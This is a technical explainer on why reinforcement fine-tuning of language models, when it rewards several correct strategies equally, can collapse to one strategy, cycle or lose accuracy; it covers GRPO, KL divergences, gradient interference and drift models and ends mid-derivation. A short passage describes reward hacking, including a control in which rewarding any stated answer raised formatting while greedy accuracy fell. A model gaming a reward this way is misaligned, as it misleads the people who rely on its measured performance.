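# Training instability when fine-tuning rewards several successful behaviours at once

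## Background: several ways to succeed and one model to train

Fine-tuning is further training that makes a model, already trained on a large body of general data, better at a narrower task. In a common method for language models, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check identifies the successful attempts, and training makes attempts like those more likely. The reinforcement-learning version of this method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

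Many tasks that suit the recipe have more than one good solution. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark of such tasks in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. One graph-colouring problem has six valid colourings, and in some of the other tasks a model can reach the same answer by different routes. The check gives every correct solution the same reward, so training has several targets at once. Training may therefore never settle, or it may settle on fewer behaviours than the reward allows. An unstable run and a stable but narrow one need different repairs.

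### A question with two good methods

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 contain the digit 7? The answer is 19. Method A counts these numbers directly. Method B counts the 81 numbers without a 7 and subtracts that from 100.

Combining steps from the two methods gives a wrong answer, even though each step belongs to a correct solution. A model that counts the numbers with a 7 and subtracts that count from 100 gets 81, and so does a model that counts the numbers without a 7 and reports that count.

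A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output, given the prompt, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs is called a *policy*. Suppose the policy before fine-tuning uses method A in 50% of its outputs, method B in 20% and a hybrid in 30%. The *reward* is 1 for an output that ends in 19 and 0 for anything else, so the policy starts at 70% accuracy. Because the model writes the second step after the first, it can make the second depend on the first, so a policy can use both methods without ever mixing them in the same output.

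A and B are *strategies*, recognisably different ways of doing the task, each of which can succeed alone. A *mode* is a separate region of high probability in a distribution, which here usually means one strategy or one distinct correct answer. Someone has to decide when two outputs count as different, and a program that checks only the final number cannot distinguish A from B. To distinguish such outputs, d'Aliberti and colleagues wrote checkers that return a label along with the verdict, so two correct outputs share a mode only if their labels match.

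Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, defined strategies by how training on one output affects others. Two outputs belong to the same strategy if making one more probable also makes the other more probable, and if both respond in nearly the same way to updates on other outputs. When they grouped correct solutions to a standard set of maths problems this way, the groups corresponded to the solution methods that a second language model had identified. The definition needs no prior list of methods, but it depends on the model and on a tolerance that the researcher picks.

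*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is. For strategies with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is the sum of −p log p over all of them. An even split between A and B has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. A 90/10 split has 0.33, and a policy that always uses A has zero. Huang and colleagues note that going from m equally likely strategies to a single one removes about log m of entropy. Entropy over individual tokens is easier to log during training, but it also includes variation in wording. It can stay fairly high even when the policy has stopped using B, or fall because the phrasing has become uniform while the policy still uses both strategies.

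### One round of training, by imitation and by comparison

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the two main training methods on a family of counting problems not unlike the one about the digit 7. The simpler of them is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. One round goes like this:

1. Sample many outputs from the model for each prompt. Chaudhry drew 192.
2. Run the checker and throw away the failures.
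3. Remove exact duplicates.
4. Train the model to imitate the outputs that remain, by raising the probability of their tokens.

When no program can judge correctness, a reward model (a second model trained to score outputs) can rank the samples instead. Lambert (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual number of samples is 10 to 30 or more per prompt.

Suppose ten samples on the digit-7 question are five of A, two of B and three hybrids, and only the seven non-hybrids pass the check. A model that imitated those seven perfectly would use A 71% of the time and B 29%, with no hybrids, so the ratio of A to B would still be five to two. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) give the general rule that the distribution the model should imitate is proportional to the reward times the old probability. With rewards of 0 and 1, this removes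 the failures and rescales the rest. But a real draw of ten samples can easily contain only one B, or none, which leaves the model with little or no B to imitate in that round.

A policy-gradient method works by comparison. Lambert writes its update as a product of two things, the direction in parameter space that makes an output more probable and a number for how good that output was. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the number from a comparison within a group:

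1. Sample a group of outputs for the same prompt. The original work used 64, Chaudhry 8.
2. Give each output its reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*.
4. Raise the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lower that of outputs with a negative one, in proportion to its size. A clipping rule stops a single batch from moving the policy too far, and many versions add a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from a fixed reference model.

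With the same ten samples, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.65 and each hybrid about −1.53. Each output of A gets the same advantage as each output of B, but the group contains five outputs of A and two of B, so the total advantage for A is two and a half times that for B.

GRPO thus directly makes hybrids less likely, while rejection sampling only leaves them out of the training data. This may partly explain why GRPO's accuracy was 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher in Chaudhry's comparison, depending on the set of prompts, even though rejection sampling's settings were tuned in a 27-run search and GRPO's were not tuned. That result comes from one synthetic task family and one 4-billion-parameter model, with three runs per condition.

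If all ten outputs in a group succeed, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no gradient, whether the outputs are an even mix or all A. The policy on this question can still shift, because updates from other prompts change the same parameters.

### What repetition adds

A single round does little harm to variety in the example above. The subject is difficult because the updated model generates the data for its own next round. If B is missing from one round's samples, that round does not reinforce it, and B can return only through whatever small probability the model still assigns it. Training on a fixed dataset of half A and half B is different because every pass includes the B examples.

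Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning is also called expert iteration, a name from earlier work that used search to find good moves. Singh and colleagues describe two versions, in which each round trains either the previous round's model or the original model on the newest samples. They chose the second to limit drift. *Echo Chamber* (2025), a study of small models trained from scratch on maths text, found that expert iteration that restarted from the original model each round moved more slowly toward one dominant answer format than policy-gradient training did. The restarts are the suspected reason, but the study did not isolate their effect.

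The methods also differ in how often the sampling policy changes. Chaudhry's repeated version of rejection sampling used three successive policies, while GRPO sampled from the current policy at each of its 300 steps. The three rounds closed about 30% of the accuracy gap between the two methods on one set of prompts.

### Five possible results

Training on A and B can produce a lasting mixture, in which the policy answers with A perhaps 60% of the time and with B about 40%. It rarely produces a hybrid, and further training barely changes these shares.

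The model can converge to one method, using A at least 99% of the time and B almost never. Its accuracy may still be perfect, so this is not a problem for a user who only wants the number 19.

Hybrid outputs can persist or even become more common. A policy that chose each of its two steps by a separate coin toss would use A a quarter of the time, use B a quarter of the time, and fail the other half by mixing the two. Although it can produce every correct step, it would succeed less often than a policy that always used A.

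The shares of A and B can also cycle, with A dominant for several hundred updates, then B, then A again. Because both methods are rewarded, accuracy could stay at 100% throughout.

The last possibility is accuracy collapse, a sudden and lasting fall in success rate. Huang and colleagues observed it in two families of language models under five common training recipes, each time after training had seemed to go well for a while. They attribute it to the loss of strategies, but the term refers to the fall itself, whatever its cause.

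Only cycling is non-convergent by definition, since the policy never reaches a stable distribution. A policy that maintains a lasting mixture has converged to the intended result. One that settles on A alone has converged but lost variety, and one that settles on a stable stream of hybrids has lost accuracy as well. The term "accuracy collapse" covers both convergent and non-convergent cases, because after accuracy drops sharply the policy may produce the same useless output every time or keep changing.

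If a training run stops early, a slow shift toward A can look like a lasting mixture.

### Neighbouring failures

Several other failures have similar names or similar symptoms.

| Failure | What is lost | How one would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Mode collapse | Most of the different ways of succeeding; accuracy may hold or rise | Sort correct outputs by strategy and count them |
| Accuracy collapse | Success on the task in training | The success rate drops suddenly and stays down |
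| Model collapse | Fidelity to real data, rare cases first, after training on generated data | Compare each generation's outputs with the original data |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Skills that the current training does not exercise | Rerun tests of the older skills |
| Reward hacking | The link between the reward and the goal behind it | Reward rises while an independent check of quality does not |

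*DeepSeekMath* contains a clear case of forgetting, in which a small model became worse at programming altogether rather than narrowing to one way of programming. The model scored 40.0% on a set of programming problems after training on code, but only 17.0% after a further stage of training on mathematics. Mixing the code and the mathematics in one stage kept the score at 39.4%.

In the running example, reward hacking would be a model that writes "19" without counting anything. Chaudhry ran a control that illustrates the general problem of a reward that misses its goal. It paid for stating a final answer, right or wrong. The share of outputs that did so rose to 99%, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7% when the model took its most probable token at each step. Accuracy on randomly sampled outputs nevertheless went up, from 42.5% to 60.3%, so better formatting can pass for better arithmetic.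 (This was a single run.)

Model collapse and mode collapse can overlap in expert iteration, where a model learns from its own outputs. The checker gives accuracy some protection by removing wrong answers before each round, but it does not restore a strategy that has stopped appearing.

### What an accuracy curve hides

Three training runs on the digit-7 question could all stay at 100% accuracy while one policy mixes A and B evenly, another has only A left, and a third swings between them. A fourth run at 50% might be producing hybrids half the time, or it might handle half of its prompts perfectly and fail on the others. A sudden drop in accuracy also has several possible causes. Chaudhry counted any output that reached a length limit as wrong, so a model can appear to lose ability when its answers have only grown longer. On the harder test problems, the limit cut off between 20% and 55%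 of the outputs from models trained with GRPO.

This happens with real models too. D'Aliberti and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 128 colouring problems, eight times each. All 1,024 answers were valid, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Because they tested a finished model, the result doesn't show which stage of training caused this concentration. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter maths model during 20 passes over its training problems. The model's spread over correct solutions kept shrinking after its accuracy on held-out problems levelled off.

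A second measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each output succeeds independently with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In practice nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), showed that putting the observed success rate into this formula gives values that are too low on average. Their estimator draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes

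pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The result is then averaged over problems. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@5 comes out at 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, where the naive formula gives 0.67. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the estimator assumes that the n samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt.

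Pass@k can show whether training helps a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve, which accuracy alone does not show. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO raised the average success rate of a single sampled output from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. But given 64 tries, the original model already solved 98.0% of the problems and the trained ones solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a difference too small to mean much on 100 problems. Training had made success more reliable without extending it to new problems. Singh and colleagues, however, found that their version of expert iteration improved pass@k as well.

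Pass@k does not count strategies either. On any one prompt, it depends only on the total probability of success. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time with A alone therefore has the same pass@k, for every k, as one that succeeds 45% of the time with A and 45% with B. The loss of B shows up in pass@k only if B solves some other problems that A does not. Telling the five results apart requires sorting the outputs into A, B and hybrids at many points during training and tracking their shares, or a summary of the shares such as pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the chance that two correct outputs to the same prompt use different modes.

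## Mathematical analysis: fitting one model to conflicting targets

A batch of successful attempts at the digit-7 question gives the model two different behaviours to imitate for the same prompt. The result of one round of training depends on how training measures error and on what the model can represent. The oldest analysis covers networks that can give only one answer per input.

### Averaging two right answers

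Suppose a robot learns to get past an obstacle by copying demonstrations. Write −1 for passing on the left, +1 for passing on the right and 0 for driving into the obstacle. Half of the demonstrations go each way. The robot's network outputs a single number y, and training minimises the squared error, which on average is

½(y + 1)² + ½(y − 1)² = y² + 1.

The loss is lowest at y = 0, which is a crash. If 70% of the demonstrations pass on the right, the loss is lowest at y = 0.4, which may well be a crash too.

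Training is stable here because the error is a parabola with one minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point if the step is small enough. The action at that minimum is one that nobody demonstrated. An error of 1 remains there, and more training cannot remove it because it comes from variation in the demonstrations.

This is an old difficulty in motor control, where a learner needs an *inverse model*, a mapping from a desired result to an action that produces it. Several actions often produce the same result. In *Forward Models*, Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) considered a "distal teacher", who supplies the desired result but not the action. They attached a second network, the *forward model*, which predicts the result of an action. Training compares the predicted result with the desired one and passes the error back through the forward model to the action. Passing the obstacle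 on either side now gives zero error and crashing gives a large error, so the average of the two successful actions is no longer the best output.

A learner of this kind still has to settle on one valid action. In the lecture notes *Learning with Distal Teachers*, Vijayakumar adds a small penalty on the size of the action as one way to choose. He also explains that plain averaging is safe only if the right answers form a convex set, so that anything between two right answers is also right. Like the distal teacher, a reward from an automatic checker depends on the result and leaves the choice of method open.

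Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, kept the demonstrations as the target and changed what the network outputs. He first showed that the obstacle example is general, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising squared error gives the average of the targets for each input. He then trained a network to choose the joint angles of a two-link robot arm, which can reach many points with its elbow either up or down. Averaging the two settings always straightens the arm, so in that region the network put the hand at the outer edge of the arm's reach.

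Bishop's alternative outputs a probability distribution built from several bell curves. For each input, the network gives the centre, width and weight of every curve, and the robot can use the centre of the curve with the largest weight. With 1,000 training points, this cut the typical positioning error from 0.0578 to 0.0053 for a robot with two links, 0.8 and 0.2 long. The mixture needs at least as many curves as there are right answers.

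Bishop makes one remark about instability. On a simpler problem with up to three right outputs per input, the ordinary network's result depended more on its architecture and starting weights than it did when each input had one right output. The network also often found much poorer solutions than the best one. This describes variation between runs, and each run may still have settled.

### Do robot demonstrations really conflict?

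Many recent robot controllers are *generative policies*, usually diffusion or flow models, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections. They had a reputation for outperforming regression, in which a network outputs one action and learns from squared error. A popular explanation was that people demonstrate a task in several ways and regression averages them, as it does with Bishop's arm.

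*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for regression as for the flow models. Earlier comparisons had often not done this. Flow was then more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks. Those tasks needed precision, such as inserting a part, and were not the ones with several obvious solutions.

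They also looked for separate modes directly. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can sometimes go round either side equally well. At such a state, the flow policy's sampled actions formed one cluster, on one side. Replacing a random sample with the mean of 64 samples should sharply reduce success if the policy mixes left and right, but success on Push-T fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. On Tool-Hang, a precision task, it fell from 0.80 to 0.76.

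The remaining test removed conflict from the data. Pan and colleagues collected new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a trained flow policy with its noise switched off, so that each observation had exactly one action. Flow still beat regression, 0.72 to 0.64. With the original human demonstrations the scores had been 0.78 and 0.58, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Pan and colleagues call this a slight narrowing and conclude that multiple modes cannot explain the full difference. That conclusion holds, but the numbers leave room for conflicting demonstrations to explain a good part of it on this task. (The new data may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons.)

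Regression can cope with demonstrations of several behaviours because, when demonstrations are few and observations have many dimensions, two people rarely do different things in the same recorded situation. A network can then learn to go left for one observation and right for a slightly different one, without averaging the two. In a kitchen task that people had completed in various orders, deterministic policies varied the order about as much as generative ones did. But when Pan and colleagues constructed data with two behaviours at exactly the same state, regression averaged them, while the generative policy learned both.

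They attribute the advantage on precise tasks to the combination of noise during training and computing the action in several steps, each with its own training signal. A two-step policy that used both roughly matched flow, even though its training target at each step is an average.

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) is consistent with the Push-T finding but treats it as a fault to repair. An ordinary diffusion policy used the less common route in 2.40% of runs. Pairing noise with demonstrations differently during training raised this to 35.00%, while the task score barely changed, from 95.16% to 95.39%. On a task with four modes, success fell from 100% to 93.33% when a missing one was recovered. *MARS Policy* (2026) takes a middle position and adds noise only when several actions are plausible, because a deterministic policy learns faster everywhere else.

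A generative policy can also merge distinct modes. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) examined policies that record the choice of branch in a hidden variable, with a penalty on how much that variable depends on the demonstrated action. On a synthetic task with four branches, the policy kept the branches separate at a penalty weight of 0.01 but merged them at 0.1.

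During fine-tuning, a language model repeatedly receives the identical prompt with different correct outputs. It therefore cannot handle conflicting targets the way regression models did in these benchmarks, but it can handle them in another way.

### How a language model can mix methods, and mix them up

In Bishop's analysis, if the target is one of N categories, coded as a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the average of the targets is the list of category probabilities. The next token is a target of this kind. If half of the examples begin with the first step of method A and half begin with the first step of method B, the best prediction is 50% for each. Sampling from this prediction gives one step or the other, never something halfway between them.

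A language model can represent the exact mixture in its data because later steps can depend on earlier ones, as in the digit-7 example. But it can also learn each step's proportions correctly and miss the dependence. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a version from method A and a version from method B, and only outputs that use a single method succeed. If the model makes an independent 50/50 choice at each step, the chance that all four steps come from A is (½)⁴, and the chance for B is the same, so only 12.5% of outputs use a single method. The other 87.5% mix the two and fail, even though each version appears at each step as often as it did in the data.

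A real model does look at what it has already written. If each later step keeps to the method of the first with probability 0.95, the share of pure outputs is 0.95³, or about 86%. Longer solutions are less forgiving. With 20 steps the same consistency gives 38%, and keeping 99% of 20-step outputs pure takes a consistency of about 99.95% at each step. (This assumes that a single slip is fatal. Some methods tolerate borrowed steps, and a model may write a correction after a slip.)

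So a language model doesn't have to produce the kind of average that makes the robot fail, but it can fail in a similar way if it doesn't fully learn how the steps depend on each other. Whether training more strongly discourages mixing methods or dropping one depends on how it measures the distance between the model and its target.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let p be the target distribution and q the model. Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization*, gives the two versions:

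forward: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

reverse: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Forward KL averages over outputs from the target, so it becomes very large if the model almost never produces something the target contains. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, so it becomes very large if the model produces something the target almost never does.

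For the four-step task, let the target be half pure A and half pure B. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Policy | Pure outputs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 50/50 choice at each step | 12.5% | 2.08 | infinite |
| 95% consistency after the first step | 86% | 0.15 | infinite |
| Always A | 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| Half pure A, half pure B | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A policy that fails 14% of the time scores far better under forward KL than one that always succeeds with A, while reverse KL gives the opposite ranking. The infinities come from probabilities of exactly zero. A language model's probabilities never quite reach zero, so in practice the penalties are large but finite.

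If the model can only make independent choices, taking the step from A with probability r each time, forward KL is lowest at r = ½, which yields 87.5% hybrids. Reverse KL is lowest at r = 0 or r = 1, which yields one method and no hybrids. This is the textbook rule that forward KL "covers" modes and reverse KL "seeks" one. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) reproduces the standard picture, which shows a target with two peaks and a model that can form only one. *Identify, Isolate, and Purge* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, warns that under forward KL the model's probability ends up in the empty regions between peaks.

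The rule no longer follows without the restriction, because a model that can represent the mixture brings both directions of the KL divergence to zero at the same distribution. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The two directions agree if the smaller model has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum, but these conditions rarely hold.

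A policy that can represent the optimum may still fail to find it. If a policy produces B once in a thousand outputs, a batch of 64 of its own samples contains no B about 94% of the time, and reverse KL estimated from that batch gives no direct information about what is missing. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another obstacle. To put all its probability on one correct output, a language model only has to favour one token at each position, but to produce the full mixture it needs the right proportions at every point where correct outputs branch. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that a weak KL penalty will drive a model of limited capacity toward few outputs. Getting the proportions right should be fairly easy with two methods that separate at the first step, but it may not be with thousands of correct outputs.

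Imitation minimises forward KL, because KL(p‖q) equals the cross-entropy loss, −Σ p log q, minus the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change. This applies to supervised fine-tuning and to one round of rejection sampling, which trains on the old policy's successes. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) adds that after supervised fine-tuning a model's entropy matches its loss. For a perfect half-and-half mixture of A and B, both equal 0.69, so a loss that stops falling there does not indicate that training failed to converge.

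Reinforcement learning usually corresponds to minimising reverse KL. In *Revisiting Generative Policies*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) write forward and reverse KL objectives for the same target, the best policy under a KL penalty toward the reference policy that collected the data. The forward version imitates stored actions and gives better ones more weight. The reverse version samples actions from the current policy and maximises their estimated value minus the KL penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the target gives some probability to everything the reference policy does, so if training eliminates one of those behaviours, the target itself cannot be the cause.

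*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says that existing RLVR methods all minimise reverse KL, which makes them prone to collapse. This fits the versions with a KL penalty. Without one, a policy gets an expected reward of 1 whether it always does A, always does B or mixes them in any proportion, so the objective doesn't favour any of these policies. If B disappears in such a run, the cause must be the path that training takes.

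Some researchers consider mode-seeking useful. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) strengthens it on the grounds that policies learned this way often perform better.

Switching between forward and reverse KL may not be enough to keep several correct answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its own penalty, which is tied to the correct outputs, with several others over five random seeds, including forward KL, reverse KL and an entropy bonus. All the others either lowered accuracy or moved further from the reference model's spread over correct outputs than the paper's penalty did. A likely reason is that an ordinary penalty toward the reference model preserves that model's mistakes along with its variety.

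Reverse KL can also make training unstable even with only one target. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) held the average action of a reference policy fixed and shrank its variance. As the variance approached zero, the gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns fell or stagnated. For Gaussian policies, the penalty contains the squared distance between the two means divided by twice the reference variance σ², so halving σ quadruples the pull toward the reference mean. Instability under a KL penalty may therefore come from a reference policy that is too narrow, rather than from having too many ways to succeed.

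### How rewarding one output changes another

Both A and B live in the same parameters θ, so training on one changes the probability of the other. To first order, the size of the effect takes three lines to derive. Training on output j, with learning rate η and weight w (its advantage in GRPO, or 1 in imitation), moves the parameters by

Δθ = η w ∇log π(j).

For a small step, the log-probability of another output i changes by about ∇log π(i) · Δθ. Substituting gives

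Δ log π(i) ≈ η w ∇log π(i) · ∇log π(j).

Rewarding j makes i more likely if the inner product of the two gradients is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The negative case is called gradient interference. Huang, Xu and Li use the same kind of comparison to define a strategy by the effects of training.

The simplest example gives each whole output its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the policy in the running example, with A at 50%, B at 20% and hybrids at 30%, the gradient of log π(A) is (0.5, −0.2, −0.3) and that of log π(B) is (−0.5, 0.8, −0.3). Their inner product is −0.32. One step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore lowers B from 20% to about 19.4%, although nothing penalised B. Some interference is unavoidable because the probabilities must add up to 1.

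Conflicting gradients need not harm either method while there are failures left to displace. Imitating five outputs of A and two of B in one averaged step raises the log-probability of A by 0.18 and that of B by 0.05 per unit of learning rate, and lowers that of the hybrid by 0.33. Once the hybrids have gone and the policy produces A and B in a ratio of five to two, the same batch produces no change, because the five pushes toward A and the two larger pushes toward B cancel exactly. Conflicting gradients are therefore compatible with convergence, and here they hold the mixture in place.

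The pulls toward A and B cancel only across the batch. When training uses one example at a time, drawn half from A and half from B, each update moves the policy toward the method in that example. At a learning rate of 0.01, the share of A in this model keeps fluctuating around 50% with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. A learning rate a hundred times smaller reduces that to about 0.25 points. The policy never settles completely, but the fluctuation is small, and the fixed data keep pulling the share back toward 50%.

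In a real network the outputs also share weights, so the inner product can have either sign. Rewarding A may raise the probability of B because both use the same arithmetic or layout, and it may lower the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated prompt. The formula is reliable only for small steps, since it omits terms that grow with the square of the learning rate.

### Removing the conflict from the gradients

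Researchers who train one network on several tasks have tried to remove interference between tasks directly. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, which computes a separate gradient for each task and checks each pair. If the inner product of g₁ and g₂ is negative, PCGrad subtracts from g₁ its component along g₂, subtracts from g₂ its component along g₁, and adds the results. The paper reports fewer conflicting gradients and substantially better learning progress.

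*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival rule, raises three objections to PCGrad. The method has no clear objective that each step improves. The random order of its projections matters in practice, which suggests that the part of the gradient it removes is not always harmful. Its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks with convex losses. Other variants described in *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) drop one of two conflicting gradients at random, or adjust gradients even when they already agree.

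A simpler alternative to gradient surgery is a weighted sum of the task losses, with weights chosen in advance. PCGrad's update is also a weighted sum of the task gradients, because subtracting a negative component from one gradient adds some of the other. Its weights are always positive, but they vary from step to step. For example, take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1), whose inner product is −0.5. Their unweighted sum is (0.5, 1), while PCGrad gives (0.8, 1.4), which equals 1.5g₁ + 1.4g₂ and is 44% longer. An experiment that reports a gain from PCGrad therefore has to show that well-tuned fixed weights and a larger learning rate do not achieve the same gain.

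Applying the rule to A and B would require a separate gradient for each method, so every successful output would need a label identifying its method. When A and B are the only outputs left in the softmax example, their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and the projection reduces both to zero. A 90/10 split would therefore stay at 90/10 whatever the data contained, whereas the plain sum would move it to the proportions in the data. The convergence guarantee still holds, because it ensures only that training reaches a point where no small step improves one objective without harming another, and every split between A and B is such a point.

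## Mathematical analysis: how repeated reward changes the shares of equally good strategies

A policy that always succeeds earns the same reward however it divides its attempts between A and B, so the reward alone cannot determine B's final share. That share depends on the update rule and the number of samples per update. Several common rules produce different final shares even when they start from the same policy.

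For example, a policy might use method A in 30% of its outputs and method B in 20%, and fail in the other 50%. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and a failure earns 0. A accounts for 60% of the successes and B for 40%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. To keep the algebra short, we treat each output as a single choice among these three possibilities, with no tokens and no shared weights.

### Filtering, refitting and luck

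Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with unlimited samples drops the failures and rescales the rest, so A's share rises from 30% to 0.3/0.5 = 60% and B's from 20% to 0.2/0.5 = 40%. Every output then passes the check, so later rounds train the model on its own distribution and leave these shares unchanged.

However, nothing returns the mixture to 60/40 if it shifts. If chance moved it to 65/35, the next round would start from 65/35, and a policy at 90/10 would also stay where it is. The shares stay fixed only if both strategies succeed equally often. If attempts at B fail 5% of the time while attempts at A always pass, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each round, and after 20 rounds it has gone from 1.5 to about 4.2.

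With a limited number of samples, the shares can shift by chance in every round. Suppose each round keeps 20 successes and the refitted model reproduces their proportions exactly. The first batch contains 12 outputs of A on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so batches with 10 or 14 are common. The new policy then uses A 50% or 70% of the time, and the next round samples from that policy.

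Population geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, describes it as a population of fixed size that reproduces in separate generations. No type has an advantage, but one eventually takes over. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the model to chains of models that learn from their predecessors' outputs. The population is the sample on which the next model trains, and diversity is H = 1 − Σp², the chance that two independent draws differ. For correct outputs, H is the same as PCMD.

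The expected loss of diversity per round is easy to derive. Let N be the number of kept successes. Two draws from the refitted model trace back to the same kept success with probability 1/N, and then they match. Otherwise they trace back to two separate draws from the old policy, which differ with probability H. Therefore

expected new H = (1 − 1/N) × H.

In the example, H starts at 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. With N = 20, its expected value after 20 rounds is 0.48 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.17. This is an average over many runs, some of which have lost a strategy by then while others are still close to an even split.

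A starts with a share of 0.6 and takes over with probability 0.6. Its expected share stays the same from round to round, and a run can end only with a share of 0 or 1, so the probability of ending at 1 must equal the starting share. B therefore takes over in 40% of runs, although it starts out less common and earns no extra reward. The usual continuous approximation gives an average of −2N[0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4] rounds before one method takes over, which is about 27 for N = 20 and about 1,350 for N = 1,000.

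By these numbers, drift alone probably does little in a short run with many samples. Chaudhry's three rounds, with 192 samples per prompt and a success rate of about 42%, would have kept roughly 80 successes per prompt before deduplication. That lowers the expected H only from 0.48 to 0.46. Rarer strategies are more likely to be lost. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives the chance that a batch of M draws misses an item of probability p as (1 − p)^M, so a strategy with 5% of the successes is absent from a batch of 20 about 36% of the time.

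The same paper proves that the randomness comes entirely from the finite sample, because the process has fixed points when the corpus is unlimited. In the paper's basic version, the model assigns zero probability to anything missing from its data, so it can never recover a lost item. A neural language model never assigns exactly zero, so B can still return. A real learner can also favour some items over others, which *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* treats as a measurable bias on top of the drift.

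These papers mostly study how models lose variety when they learn from generated data without a checker. Adding a filter doesn't affect how the shares of A and B change, as long as both always pass. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) suggests that published reports of diversity loss in language models can be read as cases where one type has taken over by drift. That is possible, but other mechanisms also leave one strategy dominant. Repeating the run with different random seeds is a better test. If drift is the cause, B should become dominant in some runs, and using more samples per round should slow the loss of variety.

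Restarting from the original model each round, as Singh and colleagues did, makes no difference in this idealised version, because an exact refit depends only on the newest samples. If restarts do preserve variety, it must be because real fine-tuning does not fit the samples exactly, so the result still depends partly on the original model's proportions.

Given enough rounds, drift converges to one strategy, because the shares stop changing only at all-A or all-B. Partway through, it looks like non-convergence, because the shares keep moving with no tendency towards either strategy.

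### Two ways of following the gradient

A policy gradient computed from very large batches follows the expected gradient, so random sampling no longer affects B's share. That share then depends on how the size of a step is measured.

As in the earlier softmax example, each possibility has an adjustable score z, called a logit, and its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

The expected reward J is p_A + p_B, which starts at 0.5. Differentiating J gives

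∂J/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − J),

where r_i is the reward of possibility i. For A this is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for B it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and for failure it is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the logits at these rates. The ratio of A to B can stay constant only if both logits rise equally fast, and they don't.

The *natural gradient* measures a step by how much it changes the policy's outputs, instead of how much it changes the parameters. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, describe it as the direction of steepest ascent under a local limit on KL divergence. To compute it, one multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output distribution is to each parameter. For this softmax policy, the ordinary gradient equals the Fisher matrix times the list of rewards. The inverse matrix cancels the Fisher matrix,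 and the logits simply change at the rate of their rewards: A and B at 1, failure at 0. The probabilities then follow

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − J),

the *replicator equation* of evolutionary game theory. Here t is training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

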